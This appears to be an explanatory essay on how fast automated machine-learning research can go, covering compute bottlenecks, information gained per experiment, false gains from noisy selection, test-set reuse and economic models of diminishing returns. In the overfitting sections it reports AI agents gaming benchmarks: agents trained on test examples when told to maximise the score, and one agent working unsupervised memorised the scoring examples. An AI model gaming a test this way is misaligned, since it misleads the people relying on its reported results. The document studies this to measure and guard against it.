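# Diminishing returns per experiment and the limits on learning in automated machine-learning research

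## The research cycle and what automation changes in it

Machine-learning research is the search for better ways to build and train AI systems. Researchers can seldom tell from theory which of two methods is better, so they run experiments in which they change something about a model, train it and measure what happens. AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, now do a large part of this work at the leading AI companies. A company can run many copies of an agent, and each copy thinks faster than a person. But each experiment still takes computing power and time, and its result contains limited information. How fast automated research can go therefore depends on how much can be learned from each experiment, whether later experiments yield less than earlier ones, and whether a more intelligent system could learn much more than people do from the same results.

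### One cycle, step by step

A research cycle is one round of proposing an idea, designing and running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports that the training step alone takes hours to days, and that researchers may repeat the cycle hundreds of times before submitting a paper. The simplest automated version is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, an agent edits a training script, evaluates the result, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026).

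One example is the choice of an optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's weights (the millions of numbers that make it up) after each batch of training text. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents nine candidate optimisers for a small language model and asked which should replace the existing one, the baseline.

The cycle starts with a proposal that one of the nine optimisers might train the model better than the baseline. Testing this requires a definition of "better". Here an optimiser passed if its loss at step 1,000 was at least 0.005 lower than the baseline's and training took no more than 25% longer. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The next step is to write a script that changes only the optimiser, so that any difference in loss comes from the optimiser or from chance.

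Each training run then occupies one GPU, the kind of processor that trains most AI models, for between 68 and 142 minutes. Because training begins from random weights, two runs of the same script end with slightly different losses. The task files therefore provide five runs for each optimiser, for a total of fifty runs and 70.6 GPU-hours. Each run prints its loss at intervals, and plotting these values against the training step gives the loss curve, which usually drops steeply and then flattens. The researcher compares the new curve with the baseline's, checks whether the gap is larger than the scatter between repeats, and decides whether to adopt the optimiser, drop it or do more runs.

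Half an hour of training each is enough to show that eight of the nine candidates cannot pass. A careful engineer would stop those eight then and finish only the runs that still matter, which takes 4.0 hours on four GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, instead finished every run and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours.

The four-hour figure is somewhat optimistic for a careful engineer, because Pakhomov and colleagues wrote that schedule knowing which candidate would pass. They calculate that giving every candidate its five runs, but stopping each one at the decisive line in its log, would take 6.5 hours. They also chose their tasks because agents kept wasting time on them, so we can't infer from this case how much time agents usually waste. The GPUs were simulated by replaying recorded training runs at their original speed and with their original losses. This matters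 little for following a research cycle, since the agent had to wait just as long and read the same numbers.

### Labour, computing power and waiting

The cycle uses two resources, cognitive labour and experiment compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking, coding and analysis, which includes proposing the optimiser, setting the rule, writing the script, reading the curve and choosing the next step. Experiment compute is the computing power that the training runs use, as distinct from the power that runs the AI researchers themselves. Using it also involves waiting, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a two-hour run. In the optimiser case, the agent's thinking cost about $2 and the GPUs it held cost about $520.

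Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, find some role for AI in every stage of research they examine, including ranking ideas, debugging code, monitoring training runs for signs of failure, and spotting patterns in the results. But monitoring a run shortens it only if there is good reason to stop it early.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searched for better model designs on a shared computing cluster. It recorded each accepted hypothesis as a change to the code and kept the rejected ones in a log. The search took about ten weeks, 2,400 GPU-hours and 150 jobs, an average of two jobs a day and sixteen GPU-hours per job. Large companies have far more hardware, and they also use much of it for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the final training runs of released models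 used only a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. At OpenAI the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Automation multiplies labour much faster than it multiplies compute. A company can add a researcher by starting another copy of a program, but another GPU-hour requires chips, electricity and a building, or has to be taken from some other use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used less agent time than human time until June 2026. By mid-August it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably too, so the record is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that writing the code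 and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute.

Automation also speeds up some kinds of labour more than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer spends eight hours thinking and coding, and the GPUs then run for four, so the cycle takes twelve hours. An agent that works thirty times as fast does the engineer's part in sixteen minutes, but the GPUs still take four hours, so the whole cycle becomes only 2.8 times faster. Even an agent that needed no time at all would make it only three times faster.

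*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a scaled-up version of this question. They were asked to imagine thirty digital copies of every employee, each thinking thirty times as fast, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labour while computing power grew only at its usual rate. The interviewees guessed that progress would become between 2 and 20 times faster, far less than the increase in labour. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. These are guesses by only five people, and they differ widely. One thought that ten years of progress would take four or five years, and another thought that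 sixty years of progress would take three.

However, labour can save compute, and much of the disagreement about automated research stems from this. In the optimiser case, the entire difference between 19 hours and 4 came from deciding which runs to stop, without adding GPUs. More compute can also fail to improve research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent repeated eight GPU-based research projects on much faster processors. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that the agent was limited by its skill at designing experiments, not by compute. I would not rely on the exact scores, because each project had only three trials and the reviewer rates agents' papers more generously than people do.

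 An agent that designs weak experiments gains little from running them faster, whatever the exact numbers.

### Three factors of research output

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on exploration in AI, breaks research output into three factors: how many experiments researchers run, how well they choose them, and how much general insight they draw from each.

The number of experiments is the easiest measure to count and to mistake for progress. Pakhomov and colleagues told two of their agents to keep every GPU busy. The share of time that GPUs stood idle while a job was ready to start fell from 5.9% to 0.5%, but the share of GPU time spent on work the answer did not need rose from 21.3% to 26.3%. On the optimiser question, every agent with this instruction launched at least 49 of the 50 runs but learned nothing extra about which optimiser to adopt.

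Choosing experiments well worked better. Pakhomov and colleagues built a tool that makes the agent write down, before any runs start, which early results would make other runs pointless. The tool then stops those runs if such a result arrives. Across five models, it removed over 80% of the extra time agents took compared with a careful schedule, although the team had tuned it on the same nine tasks. Part of choosing well is what researchers call research taste, a sense of which experiments will be worth running.

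Insight is harder to see, because two researchers can learn different amounts from the same results. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, watched agents build prediction models from tables of data. The agents analysed the data, as a human would, but didn't use the analysis in their later decisions. They also solved the same bugs over and over. Insight also has to be general. Someone who has tested nine optimisers may know only which of the nine is best, or may also have learned something about why the others failed, which will help with the tenth. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* points out that most tests of research agents measure progress on a single problem, and sets out to measure whether experience carries over to the next one.

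Automation affects these factors differently. Compute limits the number of experiments, at least for large ones. Choice and insight depend on thinking, which automation supplies in large amounts. Automated research can go much faster on the same hardware only if choice and insight improve greatly, or if a great deal of useful work can be done in experiments that need very little compute.

### Three claims about diminishing returns

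Arguments about how large those gains could be often run three claims together:

- The next experiment on a problem may teach less than the last one did. This is diminishing returns per experiment.
- A mature field may need more experiments for each equal gain. This is a rising cost of progress.
- There may be a maximum that any mind, however clever, could learn from a given set of experiments. This is a ceiling on learning.

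Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. Suppose instead that an engineer has sixteen settings to check, exactly one of which causes the crash, and that each is equally likely to be the cause. The engineer switches off eight of them and checks whether the crash goes away. Either result rules out eight settings. The next three tests narrow the remaining eight to four, then two, then one.

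Each of these four tests halves the number of possible causes, so the last gives as much information as the first, and returns per experiment do not diminish. But four yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, so no one, however intelligent, could use four such tests to pick reliably from more than 16 equally likely causes. Each fix may also take more tests than the last. If the next bug could be in any of 32 settings and the one after that in any of 64, the engineer needs five tests for the first and six for the second.

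Returns per experiment can diminish quickly without each new improvement requiring more experiments. Suppose the loss from one training run typically differs from an optimiser's true average by 0.010. Averaging two runs reduces this error to about 0.007, four to 0.005 and five to 0.0045. The second run removes 0.003 of the error and the fifth only 0.0005. But if next month's optimiser brings an equally large improvement and its runs are equally noisy, five runs will measure that improvement just as well.

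People may also be far below a ceiling or already close to it. An engineer who tests the sixteen settings one by one needs more than eight tests on average, and a cleverer colleague could halve that. An engineer who splits the remaining suspects in half with each test is already at the ceiling, so extra intelligence can't get more out of the tests themselves. It could still help before testing starts, because a colleague who knows that debugging flags often cause this sort of crash begins with fewer suspects. In the Forethought interviews, one researcher argued that many people are good at picking experiments and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get, which comes close to saying that people are already near the ceiling. Others expected that better choices could bring large gains.

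### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Software progress means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same hardware. A better optimiser is a small part of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also counts new model architectures and scaffolding, the programs around a model that help it plan and use tools. None of these requires a new chip factory, so software could in principle improve faster than hardware.

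Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems that are then better at making the next improvement. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that nobody has achieved this yet.

If each generation of AI learns much more per experiment than the previous generation, software progress could speed up sharply on existing computers, and governments would have little time to react. If people already learn nearly everything they can from their experiments, or if each gain requires more experiments than the last, the supply of computing power will determine how fast software improves, even with a practically unlimited number of automated researchers.

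## How much one experiment can reveal

The minimum of four tests to find one faulty setting among sixteen is an example of a general limit on how much any experiment can teach, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mathematician Claude Shannon developed this measure in the 1940s to study communication, and Lindley (1956) applied it to experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*.

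### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is. It is calculated from the probability p of each possible explanation: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Each of the engineer's sixteen settings has a probability of 1/16, and log₂(1/16) is −4, so the entropy is 4 bits. The entropy falls to 0 once the engineer knows the cause.

The information gain from a test is the entropy before the result minus the entropy after it. Someone planning an experiment doesn't yet know the result, so they use the expected information gain, which is the average gain over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the engineer switches off one of the sixteen settings. The crash has a 1 in 16 chance of stopping, which would identify the cause and gain all 4 bits. It has a 15 in 16 chance of continuing, which would leave fifteen possible causes and gain only 0.09 bits. The average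 is 0.34 bits. Switching off eight settings leaves eight possible causes whether or not the crash stops, so that test always gains 1 bit.

No yes-or-no test can yield more than 1 bit of information on average. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) both explain that expected information gain is symmetric. On average, the result reduces uncertainty about the cause by as much as knowing the cause would reduce uncertainty about the result. The gain is therefore the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy it would still have for someone who already knew the cause. That remaining entropy is noise, and for a yes-or-no result it can't be negative. So the gain can't exceed the outcome's entropy, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible outcomes. The engineer has 4 bits to gain and so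 needs at least four tests, both on average and in the worst case.

Noise lowers the gain further. Suppose the crash is erratic, so each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. The outcome of a halving test still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that is noise, so the test provides only 0.53 bits of information.

The limit is much looser for a training run. A run that prints its loss at intervals produces a long list of numbers, which can carry far more than 1 bit. An agent that reduces the log to "passed" or "failed" keeps at most 1 bit. Ebrahimi and colleagues state the general rule that a summary never contains more information about the unknown than the full data, and contains as much only if it keeps everything relevant. A more intelligent reader may therefore learn more than people do from the same log. The formula also assumes that researchers have already worked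 out everything that follows from what they know. Real researchers haven't, so they can also learn by thinking, without running an experiment.

A single result can leave a researcher less certain than before. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a debugging flag causes a crash and spreads the other 10% evenly over fifteen settings. The entropy is 0.86 bits. If a test rules out the flag, it corrects a mistaken belief but leaves fifteen equally likely settings, so the entropy rises to 3.91 bits. Although one result can increase entropy, the average reduction over all possible results is never negative.

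### When the next result must teach less

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that if observations are independent given the truth, a new one adds no more information, on average, to a large collection of results than to a smaller part of that collection. Independence given the truth means that someone who already knew the truth could not use one result to predict another. Training runs of the same script meet this condition if they differ only by chance, for instance in their random starting weights.

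Each repeat of the erratic crash test adds less information. The first test gives 0.53 bits, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds 0.12. Repeated measurements also have diminishing returns. Suppose the true effects of new ideas follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1%, and the error in a single run follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%. One run then gives 1.2 bits about an idea's effect, four runs give 2.0, sixteen give 3.0 and sixty-four give 4.0. After the first few runs, each further bit takes about four times as many runs in total.

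Repeated runs reveal even less if they share an error. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that correlated observations give less information about an average, so researchers need larger samples to compensate. If the correlation between errors is 0.2, no number of runs can give more information about the average than five independent runs. For example, if a benchmark's questions happen to favour one method, averaging more runs with new starting weights won't remove that advantage, because every run uses the same questions.

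The theorem does not require each experiment to reveal less than the last. The engineer's four halving tests satisfy its condition, and each gains a full bit. The theorem also concerns average gains, calculated before the engineer sees any results. If the engineer plans to test settings one by one, the second test has an expected gain of 0.331 bits, slightly less than the first. But if the first test has already failed to find the cause, the expected gain from the second rises to 0.353 bits, because fewer possible causes remain. When only two remain, one test gains a full bit.

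Without independence, a later experiment can provide much more information than an earlier one. In an example adapted from Krause and Guestrin, an engineer wants to know whether two old training runs used the same version of a dataset. Each run was equally likely to use either of two versions. Looking up the first run's version gives no information about whether the versions match. Looking up the second then settles the question, for a gain of 1 bit. Comparisons with a baseline are partly similar, since the loss of a model trained with a new optimiser means little until somebody has trained one with the old optimiser. Two changes to a model may also help only in combination, in which case testing each alone would miss the benefit.

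All these calculations start from a list of possible explanations. If the engineer switches off all sixteen settings and the crash continues, the cause was not on the list. There is now more to learn than the original 4 bits, and the engineer may learn more from the next tests than from the previous ones. The information to be gained about a fixed question eventually runs out, but a field may continue to have more to learn if its results keep raising new questions.

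### Bits and the value of a result

Measuring information in bits treats all uncertainty alike, but a result has practical value only if it can change what somebody does next. The value of information is how much better a decision is, on average, when it is made with that information. In the optimiser test by Pakhomov and colleagues, the extra runs of hopeless candidates gave information about those candidates' losses but did not help in choosing among the candidates.

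The value of each further experiment does not have to diminish even when the information it provides does. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), Krause and Guestrin prove this with a small example, which can be restated as a choice between two new optimisers. One is better than the existing optimiser and the other is worse, but nobody knows which. Each test picks the better one three times out of four. Adopting the better one gains 1 point, adopting the worse one loses 3, and keeping the existing optimiser gains nothing.

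After one test, following the result gains ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0 on average. The team would do just as well to keep its current optimiser, so the test has no value. With two tests, the team can switch only if both agree. They agree on the right optimiser with probability 9/16 and on the wrong one with probability 1/16, so the average gain is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16 of a point. The first test yields 0.19 bits and the second only 0.14, but the second is needed to make switching worthwhile.

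Bits do measure an experiment's value for one kind of decision. Lindley did not derive the measure from decision theory, but José Bernardo used decision theory to justify it in 1979, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). In the decision, as Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it, someone has to report a probability for every possible answer and is rewarded according to a logarithmic scoring rule. Most engineers have a coarser decision to make, such as whether to adopt an optimiser.

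In practice, value often levels off quickly. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* also describes a real building in which a controller set the lights using three sensors, each of which could take up to ten readings a day. With a single reading per sensor, the combined benefit in comfort and energy savings was close to that of continuous sensing. But value doesn't always level off this way. In the small optimiser example, a team that gave up after one uninformative-looking test would have stopped just before the useful one.

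### Why small gains are expensive to confirm

Because of noise, detecting a small improvement takes many more runs than detecting a large one. Suppose runs of the same script vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and a team is testing whether a new version is better than the old one. The team accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power).

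Averaging n runs reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.5% × √(2/n). To meet both conditions, the true gain must be about 2.8 times this standard deviation. Each version therefore needs about 15.7 × (noise ÷ gain)² runs, and halving the gain quadruples that number. The last column of this table gives the total GPU-hours for both versions if each run takes 1.4 GPU-hours, the average in the optimiser task of Pakhomov and colleagues.

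| True gain | Runs per version | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 16 | 45 |
| 0.25% | 63 | 178 |
| 0.1% | 393 | 1,110 |

The formula assumes that the team knows how noisy its runs are. If it has to estimate the noise from the same runs, the smallest comparison needs one or two more runs per version. Stopping early when the answer is clear lowers the average number of runs, but detecting a gain half as large still takes roughly four times as many.

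The same rule applies to the number of questions in a benchmark. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that the smallest improvement a pass-or-fail test can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Their formula also shows that when two systems answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree contribute noise. Systems that disagree on 5% of questions therefore need a quarter as many questions as systems that disagree on 20% to detect the same difference in accuracy.

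Teams can also test several changes together. If four changes each give a 0.25% gain and their effects add up, the bundle gives a 1% gain. Confirming that gain takes about 4 runs per version, compared with 63 to confirm each change separately. The team then knows that the bundle works, but not which changes in it help.

### False gains from choosing the best score

So far the team has tested one idea at a time. An automated research loop may test hundreds and keep whichever scores best. When scores are noisy, the best of many is usually too high, because the winning candidate tends to have had good luck as well as, or instead of, a good design.

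Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when none of the ideas is any good. Their imaginary loop scores a starting system and then 99 proposals that are exactly as good, adopting each proposal that beats the current best score. With independent noise, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being a new record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on up to the hundredth. These chances add up to 4.2, so the loop adopts about four "improvements" on average. The total reported gain averages about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. With noise of 0.5%, that is an apparent gain of 1.25%, more than the real 1% gain in the table. Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, chased noise of this sort.

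Chen and colleagues offer this as a benchmark for comparison, not a prediction. Candidates in a real loop are often tested on the same questions, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, which reduces the false gain. If their errors were identical, the loop would adopt none of the 99. Requiring each change to beat the current best by a margin also reduces the false gain. But the number of discarded attempts matters as much as the size of the gains when an agent reports a string of small improvements.

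### How repeated choices leak the test

Choosing among noisy scores would be a problem even if every round used fresh test questions. Reusing the same questions adds a second problem, because each score gives the agent some information about them. A system can then overfit to those questions, doing well on their accidental features without getting better at the task.

In an extreme case, an agent can raise its test score without learning anything that helps on new questions. Suppose an agent takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions it has never seen. It submits 500 sheets of random answers and receives a score for each. It reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote over the 500 sheets. These final answers will score about 71% on the test but only 50% on new questions. The agent needed only one bit from each score, namely whether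 it was above or below half. Few agents would do this deliberately, but any search that keeps what scored well and builds on it can gradually fit the test in the same way.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that limiting this leak also limits overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version in which the test results can affect the final model only through one of M messages from a list fixed in advance, so each extra bit that leaks doubles M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on n test examples then differs from the true error rate by at most √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

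With 5,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the error margin is 1.9 percentage points if no information about the test set leaks. It rises to 6.2 points after 50 bits have leaked and 18.7 points after 500. These are worst cases, and a real search may never come close to them. Dwork and colleagues also showed that researchers can safely query a test set many times in succession by using differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers so that no single example affects them much.

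### How much overfitting happens in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused public benchmarks for years, but the studies that Bertran and colleagues review found less overfitting than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of images. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public score during the contest and a separate test decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

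One explanation, from Mania and colleagues (2019), is that competing models make very similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than there appear to be. Bertran and colleagues suggest another explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions. To test this, they let Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets, with a test set that the agents could query repeatedly. Another agent condensed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to record the test questions in detail. A fresh agent given only this prompt, the training data and some starter code matched the original result, within a 5% tolerance, for 38 of 41 strategies.

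Bertran and colleagues also replaced the numerical scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its best result so far. The agents did at least as well on unseen data for all eight datasets. The researchers infer that the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to detect without exact scores. This result is less reassuring for a mature problem, where the remaining gains are close to the size of the noise.

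Agents can still overfit badly. When Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the test examples and told them to maximise the test score at all costs, they often trained on those examples. In 38 of the 102 cases where the agents set a new best, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. A fresh agent working from a short prompt failed to reproduce the advantage in all 38 cases. It also failed in 6 of the other 64, so the check raises some false alarms.

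Some agents do this without such instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents worked unsupervised on a system for processing Quran recitations. One kept its solution general even when that lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples that determined its score. Each behaved the same way in all its runs. The winning program was about ten times better on unseen data than the one engineers built by hand over months, so a loop can overfit and still produce something useful. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which studies coding agents that develop game-playing programs, also reports validation results consistent with the theory's predictions for reused test sets. The older results from human competitions are therefore a poor guide to an agent that can read the test data or that pursues the score by any available means.

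### Protecting against false gains and what it costs

Sun and colleagues designed the REUSE method for loops that must use one test set many times. The agent may study a separate development set freely, but it receives only accept-or-reject decisions from the protected test set, so information can leak only through the sequence of those decisions. REUSE counts every sequence that could have occurred and requires enough evidence to keep the total risk of any false acceptance below a chosen level.

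They tried it with a small language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying types of forest. Each search lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and they repeated the search thirty times. The table shows the results with 2,000 test examples. They measured the true gains on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | True gain (points) | Accepted changes per search | False gains in 30 searches | Final gain overstated by (points) |
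|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Test each proposal at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Split the 5% equally over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes that the simplest rule accepted were not improvements, and for another common rule the share was 20.7%. Splitting the error allowance equally across rounds prevented these false gains but also blocked most of the real ones. REUSE avoided blocking so many real gains by using more of its allowance in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

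Yet the simplest rule ended with the same true gain as REUSE, so the false gains did little damage to the final program on this task. They would matter more to a team that wanted to know which ideas work, because one in five of its lessons would be wrong. The experiment used a classification program that takes little compute to run. A team comparing training methods for a large model also has to deal with variation between runs, which a bigger or better-protected test set doesn't remove.

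The main drawback of REUSE is that the smallest gain it can reliably detect grows over successive rounds. With 2,000 test examples, eight proposals per round, a 5% error level and pairs of systems that disagree on 10% of examples, the formula of Sun and colleagues puts this threshold at about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6.0 points by round 100, after three accepted changes. Keeping it at 2.7 would take five times as many test examples. Sun and colleagues prove that some such increase is unavoidable for a class of similar rules. A reused benchmark therefore becomes less able to confirm small gains later in a search, when gains are likely to be small.

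Other safeguards require more data or computing power. Chen and colleagues recommend a final check on tasks that weren't used to make any choices, which means setting data aside. They also suggest running the same loop with scrambled feedback to measure how much apparent progress arises by chance, which can double the computing power needed. A check on fresh tasks can still mislead if its grader has the same faults as the one that guided the search. In one project that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same.

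Many projects leave out these checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% tested the result on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 22% checked the outcome of at least two complete runs of the loop. An AI assistant did most of the classification and overcounted both checks. In a random sample that a person classified independently, the figures were 45% and 14%. Complete reruns are probably rare because each one takes about as much computing power as the original search.

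## Why successive improvements become harder to find

A team's improvements would become rarer even if it could measure the quality of every idea without error. In the simplest model of research, each new idea has a quality drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the team keeps the best idea it has found so far.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

The hundredth idea has only a 1 in 100 chance of setting a new record, as in the loop that kept the best of 100 noisy scores. The hit rate, the share of tried ideas that yield a real improvement, therefore keeps falling. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 brings about 2.3 new records on average, and getting another 2.3 means going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times as many trials.

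These figures hold for any continuous distribution, but the size of the gains depends on its upper tail, which describes how common very good ideas are. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after a large number K of ideas, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is 1/K times a random factor that averages 1. The best of K ideas is therefore usually close to the quality level that only one idea in K exceeds. The table gives that level for three distributions.

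| Ideas tried | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential tail | Power-law tail, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 100 |

With an exponential tail, the chance that an idea exceeds quality x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/K, where K is the number of ideas, gives x = ln K, so each tenfold rise in K adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units, to the quality of the best find. With a power-law tail of exponent 2, the chance is 1/x². This gives x = √K, so each tenfold rise in K multiplies the quality of the best find by √10, or about 3.2.

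Returns per idea diminish in all three cases. Even with the power law, the average gain per idea falls from 0.076 units between 10 and 100 ideas to 0.024 units between 100 and 1,000.

It is hard to tell from a field's history which tail it has. With the power law, the best of 100 ideas falls between 6.6 and 31 four times out of five, a wider range than the typical gain from trying ten times as many ideas. The type of tail also depends on the units, since efficiency has a power-law tail if its logarithm has an exponential tail.

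### Kortum's search model

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this kind of sampling to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant and productivity growth had neither risen nor fallen over forty years, even though the number of industrial researchers had risen sharply.

In Kortum's model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best existing one. As the best technique improves, each patent takes more samples, so industry needs more and more researchers to keep patenting constant. A constant flow of patents gives constant percentage growth only if the average percentage improvement per patent stays constant. Kortum's earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), derives the power-law (Pareto) tail from this requirement.

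*Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, gives the formulas. With a tail exponent of 2, the average breakthrough doubles productivity. But each doubling cuts the chance that the next sample is a breakthrough by three quarters, so a fixed number of researchers would make breakthroughs less and less often. If cumulative research grows by 10% a year, productivity grows by about 5% a year.

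Computer chips are a well-known case of progress requiring more research effort over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This calculation does not show that random sampling caused the increase.

### The Jones equation and β

Economists often describe this rising cost with an equation from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster, which didn't match the record of industrialised countries. In its simplest form, the equation is:

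growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves efficiency at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the research needed for the next 1% gain doubles each time efficiency doubles, and if β is 2, it quadruples.

Kortum's model leads to the same equation. Growth is the frequency of breakthroughs times their average size. The average size is a constant percentage, while the frequency is proportional to R × A^(−tail exponent), so β equals the tail exponent. Integrating the equation over time shows that efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, once efficiency is far above its starting level. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative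 research input doubles, so r = 1/β. With β = 2, a tenfold increase in cumulative research again multiplies efficiency by about 3.2.

If the tail is exponential, no single value of β fits, because β would have to rise from about 3.3 after ten ideas to about 10 after ten thousand. Forecasts that use a β fitted to a field's past may therefore overestimate its future progress.

Estimating β is also difficult. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that researchers may leave out an important input, such as the growing computing power used in experiments. They add that often no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming research input has no effect.

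### Improvements within an agent's reach

Improvements can add up in some research, so a model that keeps only the best idea describes it poorly. In one run of autoresearch, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to a training script over two days and found about 20 that worked together. If each change had been a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, we would expect only about seven records, meaning results better than all earlier ones. Noise may explain some of the excess, since the accepted changes included new random seeds. But the agent also edited its best script each time, so it kept earlier gains.

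*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which describes this run, presents a model in which improvements accumulate. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while an agent works more cheaply but can reach only the lower ones. An improvement counts as low if the agent can find it, even if people find it difficult.

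Let λ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. Agents find improvements at rate a and people at rate h. If x is the spending on agents and y the spending on people, the share of improvements still to find is:

λe^(−ax − hy) + (1 − λ)e^(−hy)

The λ term covers improvements that both agents and people can find, and the 1 − λ term covers those that only people can find. With each unit of spending, people and agents find a constant fraction of the remaining improvements within their reach. If h is 1, people find half of the remaining improvements for 0.69 units of spending. If a is 10, agents find half of those within their reach for 0.069 units.

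### When spending should return to people

A research team should spend each unit of money where it finds the most. Suppose the agent's reach is 0.6, its rate is 10 and the human rate is 1. At the start, agents find improvements at a rate of 0.6 × 10 = 6 per unit of money, and people find them at a rate of 1. The agents' rate of return then falls quickly as they use up what they can reach. It equals the human rate of return when:

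λae^(−ax) = h[λe^(−ax) + (1 − λ)]

Solving this for agent spending gives:

x = (1/a) × ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

With these numbers, x is ln(13.5)/10, or about 0.26, and any money beyond that point should go to people. By then the agents have found 93% of the improvements within their reach, and 44% of all improvements remain to be found.

Earlier human work reduces both returns by the same factor, so the agent budget doesn't depend on human spending. It is the same for a new problem as for one that people have studied for years, as long as no agent has already worked on it.

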